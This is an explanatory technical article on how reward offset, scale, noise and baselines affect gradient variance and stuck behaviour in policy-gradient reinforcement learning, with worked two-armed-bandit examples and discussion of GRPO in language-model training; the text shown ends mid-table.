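# How reward-signal design affects variance and stuck behaviour in policy-gradient learning

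## How a policy-gradient agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program is the agent, the score is the reward, and whatever the agent acts on is its environment. The agent adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards it receives, without being shown the right action.

Policy-gradient methods are one family of algorithms for making that adjustment. In small steps over many trials, they raise the probability of actions that brought high reward and lower the probability of actions that brought low reward. Engineers use them to train robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, large language models that have already learned from text.

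Policy-gradient learning has two common problems. Updates are noisy because each is based on a limited number of random trials, and an agent may get stuck on a poor action or in a repetitive loop. Reward design affects both problems, but researchers disagree about how.

### Policy, episode and return

At each step the agent is in a situation, called the state s, and picks an action a. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it picks each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game or a trip through a maze. The return G is the total reward from a given step to the end of the episode. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

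Language models fit the same scheme. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) define the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token, a word or piece of a word. The reward is zero until the last token, when the whole answer receives one score.

The policies in most of the theory are softmax policies. The agent holds a number h(a), a preference, for each action and converts the preferences into probabilities:

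π(a) = exp(h(a)) / Σ exp(h(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

Only the differences between preferences affect the action probabilities, so adding 1,000 to every preference changes nothing. An action's probability can get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 but never reaches either. In a large system, a neural network computes the preferences, and learning changes the network's adjustable parameters, together called θ.

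### The REINFORCE estimator

The agent's objective J(θ) is its expected return. To increase it, the agent needs the policy gradient ∇J(θ), the direction of change in the parameters θ that raises expected return fastest. This gradient is hard to compute directly because θ affects expected return only through the probabilities of the possible episodes, and there are far too many episodes to list.

A short piece of calculus, the log-derivative step, gets round this. Write P(τ) for the probability of an episode τ and G(τ) for its return. Then

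J(θ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ), and so ∇J(θ) = Σ ∇P(τ) G(τ).

The derivative of a logarithm is ∇ log P = ∇P / P, which means that P ∇ log P can stand in for ∇P:

∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ) ∇ log P(τ) = E[G(τ) ∇ log P(τ)].

The right-hand side is an average over episodes, each weighted by its own probability. The agent can therefore estimate it by acting and averaging what happens. One obstacle seems to remain, since P(τ) includes the environment's own probabilities, which the agent does not know. But the logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and, as the derivation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit, the environment's terms do not depend on θ and have zero gradient. What is left is

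∇J(θ) = E[G Σ ∇ log π(a | s)], with the sum running over the steps of the episode.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built a class of learning rules on this result and named it REINFORCE. In its basic form the agent plays an episode and then, for each action it took, moves θ by

α G ∇ log π(a | s),

where α is the step size. The vector ∇ log π(a | s) points in the direction that most increases the probability of the action just taken, and the return sets how far to go. Since an action cannot affect rewards that came before it, the usual version counts only the return that followed. The division by π hidden inside ∇ log π also matters: the agent samples common actions more often, so each sample of them has to count for less.

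Williams proved that the average update lies along the true gradient or, in statistical terms, that the estimator is unbiased. He noted that he had not proved where the process ends up. A single update can point the wrong way, and a series of them can take the agent somewhere the average update would not. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) presented the policy gradient theorem, the general result behind later algorithms. The theorem uses the expected return of an action, Q(s, a), where REINFORCE uses one sampled return.

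### Baselines and advantage

If every return is positive, REINFORCE raises the probability of every action the agent takes, even the worst one. This still works on average, because better actions get larger updates and the probabilities must sum to one. But it is inefficient, and the standard remedy is to subtract a number b, called the baseline, from the return before updating.

The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the sampled action. The proof takes one line. The extra term is b times the average of ∇ log π, and

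Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update, because the action probabilities sum to one for any θ and their gradients therefore sum to zero. The baseline may depend on the state or on other episodes. Changing it from zero to 1,000 would leave the average update the same, though individual updates would differ greatly.

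A common baseline is the value V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy. Subtracting it gives the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. An action with positive advantage becomes more likely even if its return was low.

### On-policy sampling and entropy

The derivation averages over episodes that the current policy produces. Learning only from such episodes is called on-policy sampling, and it creates a feedback loop because each policy update changes the data used for the next one. An action with probability 0.001 is sampled about once in a thousand tries, however good it is.

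Large language-model systems are rarely strictly on-policy. Han and Hu explain that separate software generates the answers and trains the model, and the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Engineers correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the policy that generated it. They usually cap these ratios to keep them from becoming too large. Han and Hu show that the baseline proof fails when the ratios are capped, so adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update. The textbook invariance therefore holds only approximately in much of current practice.

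Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions. For one state it is −Σ π(a) log π(a). Using natural logarithms, two equally likely actions give 0.69, nine equally likely actions give 2.20, and a 99-to-1 split between two actions gives 0.06. When entropy is low, the agent seldom tries anything but its most likely actions. Many practitioners therefore add an entropy bonus, an extra reward of −log π(a | s) times some weight, which is larger for less likely actions. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, point out that this bonus changes the objective, so the policy that maximises the new objective may not achieve the best return on the original task.

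### PPO and GRPO

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. For each sampled action with advantage A, it computes the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its old one, and it maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A. With ε = 0.2, if an action has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.01, raising its probability above 0.012 does not increase the objective any further. PPO normally needs a second learned model, the critic, to estimate values.

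GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, has no critic. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the advantages before division are +0.75 and −0.25. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward-driven gradient. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the version without division as REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline, and notes that every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whether or not it mattered to the argument.

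### A two-armed bandit

The smallest useful example has one state and two actions. Researchers call such a task a bandit, after the slot machine. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, use a version in which one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the chance of pulling the better arm is

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)).

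Let the arms pay r₁ and r₀ on average, with a gap Δ = r₁ − r₀. The expected reward is p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀. The derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) Δ.

REINFORCE gets to the same place by sampling. For this policy ∇ log π equals 1 − p after a pull of the better arm and −p after a pull of the worse one, a formula already in Williams's paper. Weighting the two possible updates by their probabilities gives

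p(1 − p)(r₁ − b) − (1 − p)p(r₀ − b) = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀),

and the baseline has dropped out, as it should.

With a gap of 1, the expected gradient peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. At both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99 it is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as large. This is harmless near 0.99, where the agent has little left to learn, but near 0.01 the agent is almost always wrong and has almost no gradient to correct it. An agent that followed the exact gradient with a step size of 0.1 would need about 1,080 updates to climb from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5, and would spend nearly half of them getting from 0.01 to 0.02. It would need about 130 updates to get from 0.5 to 0.9.

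The delay comes entirely from the sigmoid, since the calculation uses the exact gradient and therefore has no noise. The natural policy gradient, which measures steps by the change in the policy rather than in its parameters, removes the factor p(1 − p) and has an expected value of Δ everywhere. But estimates of it from samples can be very noisy. By Chung and colleagues' formula, at p = 0.01 and with no baseline, the estimate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of nearly 10.

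### Three quantities called variance

Papers on this subject use the word "variance" for at least three things, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

Gradient variance is how much the estimated gradient varies between samples while the policy stays fixed. Reward spread is the variance or standard deviation of reward across the outputs that the current policy produces in one situation. Reward noise is randomness in the reward for the same action in the same situation, as when a slot machine pays out at random or a human rater changes their mind.

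Williams made a related distinction when he listed three sources of randomness in reward: the input the environment presents, the output the network chooses, and the reward the environment then gives for that pair. Reward spread, as used here, comes from the network's choice of output, while reward noise comes from randomness in the reward given after that choice.

In the bandit, each of these quantities has a formula. Without noise, the reward spread is p(1 − p)Δ². For rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline b, the gradient variance is p(1 − p)(1 − p − b)². The table gives values for baselines of zero and the policy's average reward, which here equals p.

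| Chance p of the better arm | Expected gradient | Reward spread (variance) | Gradient variance, b = 0 | Gradient variance, b = p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0097 | 0.0095 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.073 | 0.058 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.058 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.000001 | 0.0095 |

At p = 0.5 the reward spread is at its maximum, yet with a baseline of 0.5 the gradient variance is zero. Pulling either arm raises θ by 0.25 times the step size, because a below-baseline reward from the worse arm shifts the policy toward the better one. Replacing that baseline with −10 raises the gradient variance to about 28 without changing the reward spread. The last two rows also show that using the average reward as the baseline does not always minimise gradient variance; in this example, a baseline of 1 − p does.

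Adding random noise with variance 1 to each reward raises the gradient variance by 0.25 at p = 0.5. The expected gradient does not change. No baseline can remove the added variance, because a baseline must be independent of the noise.

Advice to "reduce variance" is ambiguous. It can mean reducing reward noise, which makes the gradient estimate more precise, or narrowing the reward spread between good and bad actions, which weakens the signal the agent learns from. In the table, the expected gradient equals the reward spread. For GRPO, Mishra and colleagues find that the size of the gradient scales with the standard deviation of reward under the current policy. But the measured standard deviation includes grading noise as well as real differences between answers, so a noisy grader can create a spread in rewards even when all the answers in a group are equally good.

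### What a designer controls

A designer can alter the reward in several ways without changing the intended task. The simplest is to add a constant, called an offset, to every return. This acts like a shift in the baseline, so it changes individual updates but not their average. Williams noted that if reward is always positive and there is no baseline, a two-action learner performs a kind of biased random walk and can end up on the worse action. If the constant is instead added at every step and episodes vary in length, it gives the agent an incentive to prolong them or, if negative, to cut them short.

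Scale is the size of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the expected gradient by ten and the gradient variance by a hundred. For plain REINFORCE, this has the same effect as multiplying the step size by ten. Many optimisers rescale gradients automatically, which offsets much of this effect, and GRPO cancels it within each group by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

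Random payoffs and inconsistent judges make reward noisy. Density is how often reward arrives. When reward comes only at the end, the agent has to work out which of its actions earned it. Williams found the episodic form of REINFORCE especially slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that came before the reward. The usual response is reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps.

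Finally, rewards differ in how finely they distinguish between outputs. A pass-or-fail test gives zero to both a nearly correct program and gibberish, while a score based on the share of tests passed separates them. These properties are interdependent. Replacing a pass-or-fail test with a graded score from a model gives finer distinctions but very likely adds noise.

### Perseveration

Perseveration means repeating an action or loop when a better one is available. Psychologists use the word for people and animals that keep repeating a response after it stops being useful. Writers on policy gradients tend to use other phrases. For example, Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) describe policies "trapped in sub-optimal behavior" after their entropy has collapsed, in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*.

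Their test environment helps to separate a failure of learning from a mistake in the reward, which can produce the same behaviour. An agent moves around a square and loses 0.01 points of reward per step. Reaching a nearby goal earns 1 point, and reaching a more distant one earns 10. If the agent always walks to the nearby goal, it gives up almost nine points per episode, so something in the learning process must be keeping it from switching to the distant goal. Now suppose the designer still wants the agent to reach the distant goal but has mistakenly set the reward there to 0.5. Walking to the nearby goal is now optimal, so a better learning algorithm would only learn to do it sooner.

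We can tell the cases apart by comparing the returns of the repeated behaviour and the preferred alternative under the reward the agent trains on. The agent has failed to learn if the alternative has the higher return, and the reward is misspecified if the alternative has the lower one.

Bolland and colleagues distinguish failures to learn caused by defects in the objective from those caused by defects in the gradient estimates. They illustrate a defect in the objective with a car that is at rest on the higher of two valley floors and earns more reward the deeper it is. The car has to climb over a peak to reach the deeper floor, and the return has a local maximum, a policy that small changes only make worse even though a very different policy is better. The two-armed bandit has no such maximum because its expected gradient favours the better arm at every value of p. An agent stuck at p =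 0.01 is there because the gradient is small or because its samples have produced updates in the wrong direction.

Researchers offer four main explanations of why agents get stuck, and many accept more than one. The first is that gradient estimates are so noisy that the agent makes little progress or drifts towards a poor policy. The second is that early updates make recently sampled actions so probable that the agent stops trying the alternatives before it has learned how good they are. The third is that the agent's outputs earn nearly equal rewards, leaving almost no gradient to follow. The fourth is that the agent has learned correctly from a reward that reinforces the wrong behaviour.

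## The view that noisy gradients are the problem

REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average, but each update relies on an estimate from one episode or a modest batch. The return multiplies every term in that estimate, so two reward functions can have the same expected gradient but very different amounts of noise. According to the first explanation, reward design matters because it sets the noise level, and this noise holds agents back because most of their updates cancel out or a few unlucky ones lead to a poor policy.

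### What raises the variance

*Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) defines the noise-to-signal ratio as the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n, so the ratio is also the number of samples needed for the typical error to shrink to the length of the true gradient. The table applies this measure to the two-armed bandit at p = 0.5, where the estimate from one pull is (reward − baseline)/2 for the better arm and −(reward − baseline)/2 for the worse arm.

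| Better arm pays | Worse arm pays | Baseline | Mean gradient | Variance | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1 |
| 101 | 100 | 0 | 0.25 | 2,525 | 40,401 |
| 101 | 100 | 100.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, one time in 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.4 | 198 |

With rewards of 1 and 0, the two possible estimates are 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and each lies 0.25 from it, so the variance is 0.0625. Raising the rewards to 101 and 100 leaves the choice between arms unchanged, but the estimates become +50.5 and −50. The mean is still 0.25, but the variance is now 50.25 squared, or about 2,525. With a step size of 0.1, a single pull moves p from 0.5 to either 0.994 or 0.007, depending on the arm pulled. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from the rewards makes both estimates 0.25, which reduces the variance to zero.

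Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the ratio of noise to signal in the gradient. Scale causes trouble when tasks with different reward sizes share one step size. If one game gives rewards in the thousands and another gives single points, the first supplies nearly all the gradient in a mixed batch and nearly all the noise, and the second game's signal is too small to detect against that noise.

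Rare large payoffs are harder to deal with than an offset. In the last row, the better arm still averages 1 point per pull, but each pull has a 1% chance of paying 100 points and otherwise pays nothing. The variance stays at 12.4 even with the best constant baseline, 0.5. At p = 0.5, a batch of 100 pulls has a 61% chance of containing no 100-point payoff, in which case the rewards give no information about which arm is better.

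Delay adds noise because a late reward reaches the agent together with all the rewards in between. Suppose each step's reward has independent noise with a variance of 1. In a long episode, the noise in the discounted return then has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²), or about 5 for γ = 0.9, 50 for γ = 0.99 and 500 for γ = 0.999. A designer can reduce this noise by discounting heavily, but the agent then neglects distant consequences. In *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Weaver and Tao (2013, first presented in 2001) describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance and look for a baseline that eases it.

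### The minimum-variance baseline

Any constant baseline leaves the average update alone, so the natural choice is the one that gives the least variance. Write g for ∇ log π(a), and take a single parameter to keep the notation simple. The variance of the estimate is

Var = E[(R − b)² g²] − (∇J)².

The last term does not depend on b. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives E[(R − b) g²] = 0, and so

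b* = E[R g²] / E[g²].

This is an average of the returns, each weighted by g². With many parameters, g² becomes the squared length of the gradient vector. *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) derives the general version, in which the baseline may depend on what the agent observes. It also shows that using a constant baseline b instead of the optimal b* adds E[g²](b − b*)² to the variance. In the offset example, E[g²] is 0.25 and b* is 100.5, so a baseline of zero adds 0.25 × 100.5², which is the entire variance of 2,525.

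The value function weights returns by probability alone. The gap between the two is

b* − V = Cov(R, g²) / E[g²],

and it vanishes only when the return is uncorrelated with the squared gradient. In the two-armed bandit the correlation is strong, because a pull of the rarer arm moves θ further. Substituting g = 1 − p and g = −p gives

b* = (1 − p) r₁ + p r₀.

The baseline b* is the average reward with the two arms' probabilities swapped, a result that Weaver and Tao credit to Peter Dayan in 1990. If the better arm is chosen with probability p = 0.9 and the rewards are 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.9. Using 0.9 as the baseline gives a gradient estimate of 0.01 when the better arm is pulled and 0.81 when the worse arm is pulled. With b* = 0.1, both estimates are 0.09, which is the true gradient.

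The belief that the value function is the best baseline persists. *Subjective functions* (2025), for example, states that it gives the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator. The mistake is often harmless because, by Weaver and Tao's theorem, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as γ approaches 1. This happens because most of the rewards in a long return come well after the action and have little to do with g² at that step. In their three-state test problem, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at γ = 0.4 and very close to the average at γ = 0.99.

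Weaver and Tao's experiment with the acrobot, a simulated two-link gymnast on a high bar, is good evidence for the variance view. The reward was the height of the gymnast's tip above its lowest point, so it was never negative. They trained 100 controllers with an average-reward baseline and 100 without, using the same task and reward. Apart from a few bad runs, the controllers with the baseline reached an average reward just over 1.2, equal to the best controller the researchers could write by hand. Those without it reached that level far less reliably.

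*Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* supports the same conclusion with an informal demonstration on a simpler problem. An agent draws a number from a bell curve and is penalised by half the squared distance between that number and a target of 5. Its average reward starts at −14.5, which acts as a large negative offset. When the target was noisy, learning was highly unstable without a baseline, but using a running average of past rewards as the baseline was enough to make it converge.

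### Later rewards only, and the effect of length

In episodes with many steps, the standard estimator counts only the rewards from each action onward, called the reward-to-go. This also usually reduces variance, because earlier rewards contribute zero on average and tend to add noise. But dropping them can sometimes increase variance. If an episode always pays +1 and then −1, the total return is always zero, so a gradient estimate that uses it has no variance. The earlier reward acts as a perfect baseline for the second action. Without it, that action's reward-to-go is −1, and the estimate varies with the action sampled.

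In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, the AI researcher Eric Jang (2026) withdrew his podcast claim that treating each token of a language model's answer as a separate action makes the variance grow with the square of the answer's length. If an answer earns one reward R at the end, every token has the same reward-to-go, so the gradient estimate is R times the sum of the token gradients whether the action is the whole answer or each token. If each token earns its own reward, treating tokens as separate actions gives lower variance, because each token's gradient is not multiplied by rewards earned before that token.

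Length still matters in both versions. The variance of a sum of T terms contains T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances, so an answer of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 covariance terms. Jang notes that the variance grows with the square of T in the worst case, when the terms tend to be positively correlated. If the reward is unrelated to the tokens, the covariances vanish because each token's gradient averages to zero whatever came before it, and the variance grows only in proportion to T. Real tasks presumably fall somewhere between. According to Jang, laboratories still score whole answers because rewards for single tokens are hard to get right, so a designer who adds them to reduce noise may reward the wrong thing.

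### Learned values and generalized advantage estimation

In a large task, the best baseline differs from state to state and no one can compute it exactly, so the usual approach is to subtract a critic's prediction of the return. If the critic is wrong, the gradient estimate is noisier but still unbiased. Potential-based shaping, which adds intermediate rewards derived from a score for each state, can act as the same kind of baseline.

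Even a perfect critic, used as a baseline, removes only part of the noise. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance into three parts, which come from the states the agent visits, the actions it picks there, and what happens afterwards. A baseline affects only the second part. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, the variance from what happens afterwards was much larger than the action variance that remained after subtracting a good state baseline.

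Reducing the third part means replacing some of the sampled future with the critic's prediction. The building block is the one-step error

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which measures how much better the step turned out than the critic expected. Generalized advantage estimation, introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up these errors with shrinking weights:

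A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the first error, so it relies on the critic for everything after the next reward. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the sampled return minus V(s_t). Values of λ in between mix the two estimates.

A small example shows what the mixing costs. An agent is in a state worth 0.5. It takes an action that earns nothing and leads to a state worth 0.2, where the episode ends with a reward of 1 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The action's true advantage is therefore −0.3. The critic has the first state right but values the second at 0.8. Without discounting, the estimates are:

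| λ | Mean estimate of the advantage | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | −0.27 | 0.144 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.16 |

At λ = 0 the estimate has no noise, but the agent reinforces a bad action every time. More samples would not help, because the error is in the critic. At λ = 1 the estimate is correct on average but noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 0.95 as a common starting value. In this example, that value keeps most of the correct signal and nearly all the noise.

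According to the 2015 paper, γ below 1 biases the gradient however good the critic is, while λ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate. In its experiments, the best λ was much lower than the best γ. But a low λ is riskier when rewards are delayed. If the critic has not learned to expect a reward 50 steps away, then with λ = 0.95 and no discounting, only about 8% of that reward is credited to the action that earned it. The gradient is less noisy, but it barely reflects the event the designer cares about.

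### Normalisation and clipping

Many implementations also normalise advantages across a whole batch, much as GRPO does within each group. Subtracting the mean removes an offset such as the 100 points in the bandit. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the batch's noise-to-signal ratio, because it scales both equally. Tucker and colleagues describe it as an adaptive learning rate that bounds the gradient variance. It usefully prevents a change in reward scale from ruining a run, but it scales real and random differences alike. If every action is equally good and the rewards differ only by noise of 0.01, normalisation enlarges that noise to a standard deviation of 1.

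Dividing the rewards themselves by a running standard deviation has a similar effect across a whole run. A source that gives 100 points once in a hundred tries has a standard deviation of about 10, so division shrinks an ordinary one-point difference to 0.1. Subtracting a running mean from each step's reward is riskier when episodes vary in length, because it shifts the reward at every step and the total shift therefore depends on episode length.

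Reward clipping limits every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. It is the most effective remedy for rare large rewards and the only one here that discards information about the task. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 100 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise. The second action's reward has a mean of 5 and a variance of 475. Clipping at 1 reduces the variance to below 0.05, but it also reduces the mean to 0.05, so the agent should now prefer the first action. In the environment of Jordan and colleagues, clipping at 1 would also change the task. The nearby and distant goals would give the same reward, and because every step carries a penalty, walking to the nearby goal would become the correct policy.

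Clipping the gradient, which limits the length of each update without changing the reward, can also erase the signal. In the bandit with rewards of 101 and 100 and no baseline, the gradient estimates are +50.5 and −50. A limit of 10 turns them into +10 and −10, and their mean is zero. Clipping has removed the half-point difference in size between the estimates, which was the agent's only evidence about which arm is better. Subtracting a baseline before clipping avoids the problem.

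### Noise across the course of training

The gradient noise a designer sees when tuning the reward at the start of training may change later. Han and Yang computed the noise-to-signal ratio of plain REINFORCE exactly for simple control problems in which the agent draws its action from a bell curve around a preferred value. When that curve is narrow compared with the range of starting states, the ratio grows as the inverse square of its width, so halving the agent's exploration roughly quadruples the ratio. With a narrow curve, even small deviations from the preferred value are rare and the probability changes steeply, and the division by probability inside ∇ log π magnifies the effect of those deviations.

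The effect of episode length on variance also depends on the task. In four small systems that Han and Yang compared, the variance levelled off with length when the controlled system was stable, grew roughly polynomially at the edge of stability, and grew exponentially when the system was unstable. Long episodes therefore become noisy when early errors compound, not simply because they are long.

Han and Yang then tracked the ratio during training and found that it typically rose as the policy approached the optimum. Training converged smoothly with exact gradients but began to oscillate with gradients estimated from samples. With smaller batches and larger learning rates, one inaccurate step near the optimum could shrink the exploration width, which raised the ratio further, and the policy collapsed. This shows how noise alone can ruin a good policy. However, the analysis leaves out baselines.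 Some of the rise in the ratio is also unavoidable, because the true gradient goes to zero at any optimum.

It is less clear that the same mechanism explains an agent that never finds a good policy. In the bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the ratio of the gradient's variance to its squared mean is 1 when the probability p of choosing the better arm is 0.5, and 99 when p is 0.01. Adding reward noise with a variance of 1 raises these ratios to 5 and 200. Each sample therefore gives an agent stuck on the worse arm very little information, but without reward noise its gradient variance is lower than at p = 0.5. The ratio is high because the mean gradient has shrunk, and reducing only the noise does not make the mean gradient any larger.

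### Baselines from past training

Language-model training has revived the search for better baselines, because GRPO's baseline is the mean reward of a small group of answers. With eight answers and a success rate of one half, that mean has a standard error of 0.18, which is large for rewards of 0 and 1. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) steadies the baseline with rewards from earlier in training. The method sorts prompts into clusters of similar meaning, keeps a running mean and variance of reward for each cluster, and blends these with the current group's statistics. It gives the history more weight when the history's estimated standard error is small.

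Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, for 500 iterations with eight answers per prompt. BV-Blend averaged 51.7 on six mathematics scores, against 45.5 for their own GRPO run. A fixed half-and-half blend averaged 43.7, which was worse than using no history. A steadier baseline is evidently not enough if it reflects the wrong prompt, since similarly worded problems can differ widely in difficulty.

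The result supports using better baselines but does not show that lower variance caused the gain. If all eight answers to a prompt fail, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the group adds nothing to the gradient. If the cluster's past success rate is 0.3 and the history has a weight of one half, BV-Blend gives each of these answers an advantage of about −0.46, so the group does contribute. Chang and colleagues report that many more prompts kept a usable signal under their method, and some or all of the gain may come from those extra prompts.

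### Where reported gains came from

Tucker and colleagues raise a more general doubt about the evidence. Several research groups had proposed baselines that depend on the action as well as the state. Such a baseline would bias the gradient, so the methods add a term to correct the bias. In principle, they can remove all the variance due to the choice of action. The groups reported faster learning and attributed it to lower variance.

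But the published code for Q-Prop, one of these methods, normalised the main term by its standard deviation and left the correction term as it was. The two no longer cancelled, so the gradient was biased. Tucker and colleagues normalised both terms and ran each version ten times. On two simulated robots, the repaired method did about as well as TRPO, an older method without the new baseline, while the biased original beat both. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, the three hardly differed.

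Another group had reported that an action-dependent baseline cut variance by up to a factor of a million. Tucker and colleagues traced this result to a poorly trained critic, and an ordinary state baseline reduced variance about as much. They allow that action-dependent baselines might still help where a single action can decide the outcome, such as a step over a cliff.

Tucker and colleagues' own remedy partly supports the variance view. The benchmark episodes had a fixed length, but most critics ignored how much time remained and so overestimated the return near the end. Their critic accounts for the remaining time. It added no bias and improved learning over TRPO in the tasks they tried, so better baselines can help for the reason the theory gives. But Q-Prop shows that faster learning after a supposed variance reduction is weak evidence that variance was the obstacle. Chung and colleagues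 ran a stronger test by holding the variance fixed and changing only the baseline.

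## The view that early commitment is the problem

The second explanation of stuck behaviour is a feedback loop in on-policy sampling. When an early update raises an action's probability, the agent samples that action more often, so the probability has more chances to rise again. The agent also samples the alternatives less, so it gathers evidence in their favour more slowly. Chung and colleagues use the term committal behaviour for updates that make recently sampled actions more likely regardless of their quality, and they attribute the problems it causes to on-policy sampling.

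### A reward that carries no information

Suppose both arms of the two-armed bandit always give a reward of 1, so every policy is equally good. The agent uses plain REINFORCE with a step size of 1 and no baseline. Its first pull moves θ by 0.5 and raises the probability of the arm it pulled from 0.5 to about 0.62. A second pull of the same arm moves θ by another 0.38 and raises the probability to 0.71. After five pulls in a row, it is 0.83. Because each pull makes another pull of the same arm more likely, the chance that the first five pulls all land on one arm is 27%, compared with 6% if both arms stayed equally likely.

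The expected update is still zero throughout. When the favoured arm has probability 0.83, pulling it moves θ by 0.17 in its favour, and pulling the other arm moves θ back by 0.83. The backward move is about five times as large but happens about a fifth as often, so the two cancel on average. They cancel only across many agents, however, and each agent still drifts. Its steps shrink as it nears certainty, so an agent that gets there tends to stay for a long time. After many pulls, most agents strongly prefer one arm, even though the reward doesn't favour either.

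The sign of the reward, which a constant offset can change, determines whether the agent tends to repeat its last action or avoid it. If both arms always give a reward of −1, the first pull lowers that arm's probability to 0.38, and the agent will probably try the other one next. With rewards of 1 and a baseline of 1, the probabilities don't change. Without a baseline, a fixed bonus for finishing an episode pushes the agent towards repeating its actions.

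The same thing happens in language-model training when several answers are equally correct. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a toy policy with GRPO for 300 steps on a problem with three correct tokens. Even from a uniform start, one token ended up with nearly all the probability in each of five runs. Random sampling drew some tokens more often at first, and later updates widened the difference. Once a token is so rare that a sampled group seldom contains it, it gets almost no gradient and cannot recover.

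GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, but this does not stop the loop. When some answers are wrong, every correct answer still has a positive advantage. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers take the other 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The exact softmax gradient multiplies each advantage by the answer's probability, so it raises the first answer's preference by 0.16 and the second's by 0.08 per unit of step size. The more common answer's lead therefore grows, even though both answers earn the same reward.

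This calculation involves no sampling, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues from the same kind of loop that collapse would occur even with perfect exploration and no noise. It proposes dividing each final reward by the probability of the outcome. The argument applies when a designer wants the policy to keep producing several good answers. Losing one of two equally good answers doesn't reduce expected reward, so it counts as perseveration in the sense used here only if the policy also loses a better alternative.

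### An agent that picks the worse arm forever

Chung and colleagues show that the loop can also defeat an informative reward. In their two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, the agent follows the natural policy gradient, whose estimate divides by the probability of the arm it pulled:

- after a pull of the better arm, θ changes by α(1 − b)/p;
- after a pull of the worse arm, θ changes by αb/(1 − p).

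Take a step size α of 1 and a baseline b of −1. The updates are then the same as for rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline, so this is another case of an ordinary positive offset. A pull of the worse arm lowers θ by 1/(1 − p), which makes the worse arm more likely next time. Starting from p = 0.5, an agent that happens to pull only the worse arm goes through these steps:

| Pull | Chance of the worse arm | Chance of an unbroken run so far | θ afterwards |
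|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.440 | −3.14 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.422 | −4.18 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.416 | −5.19 |
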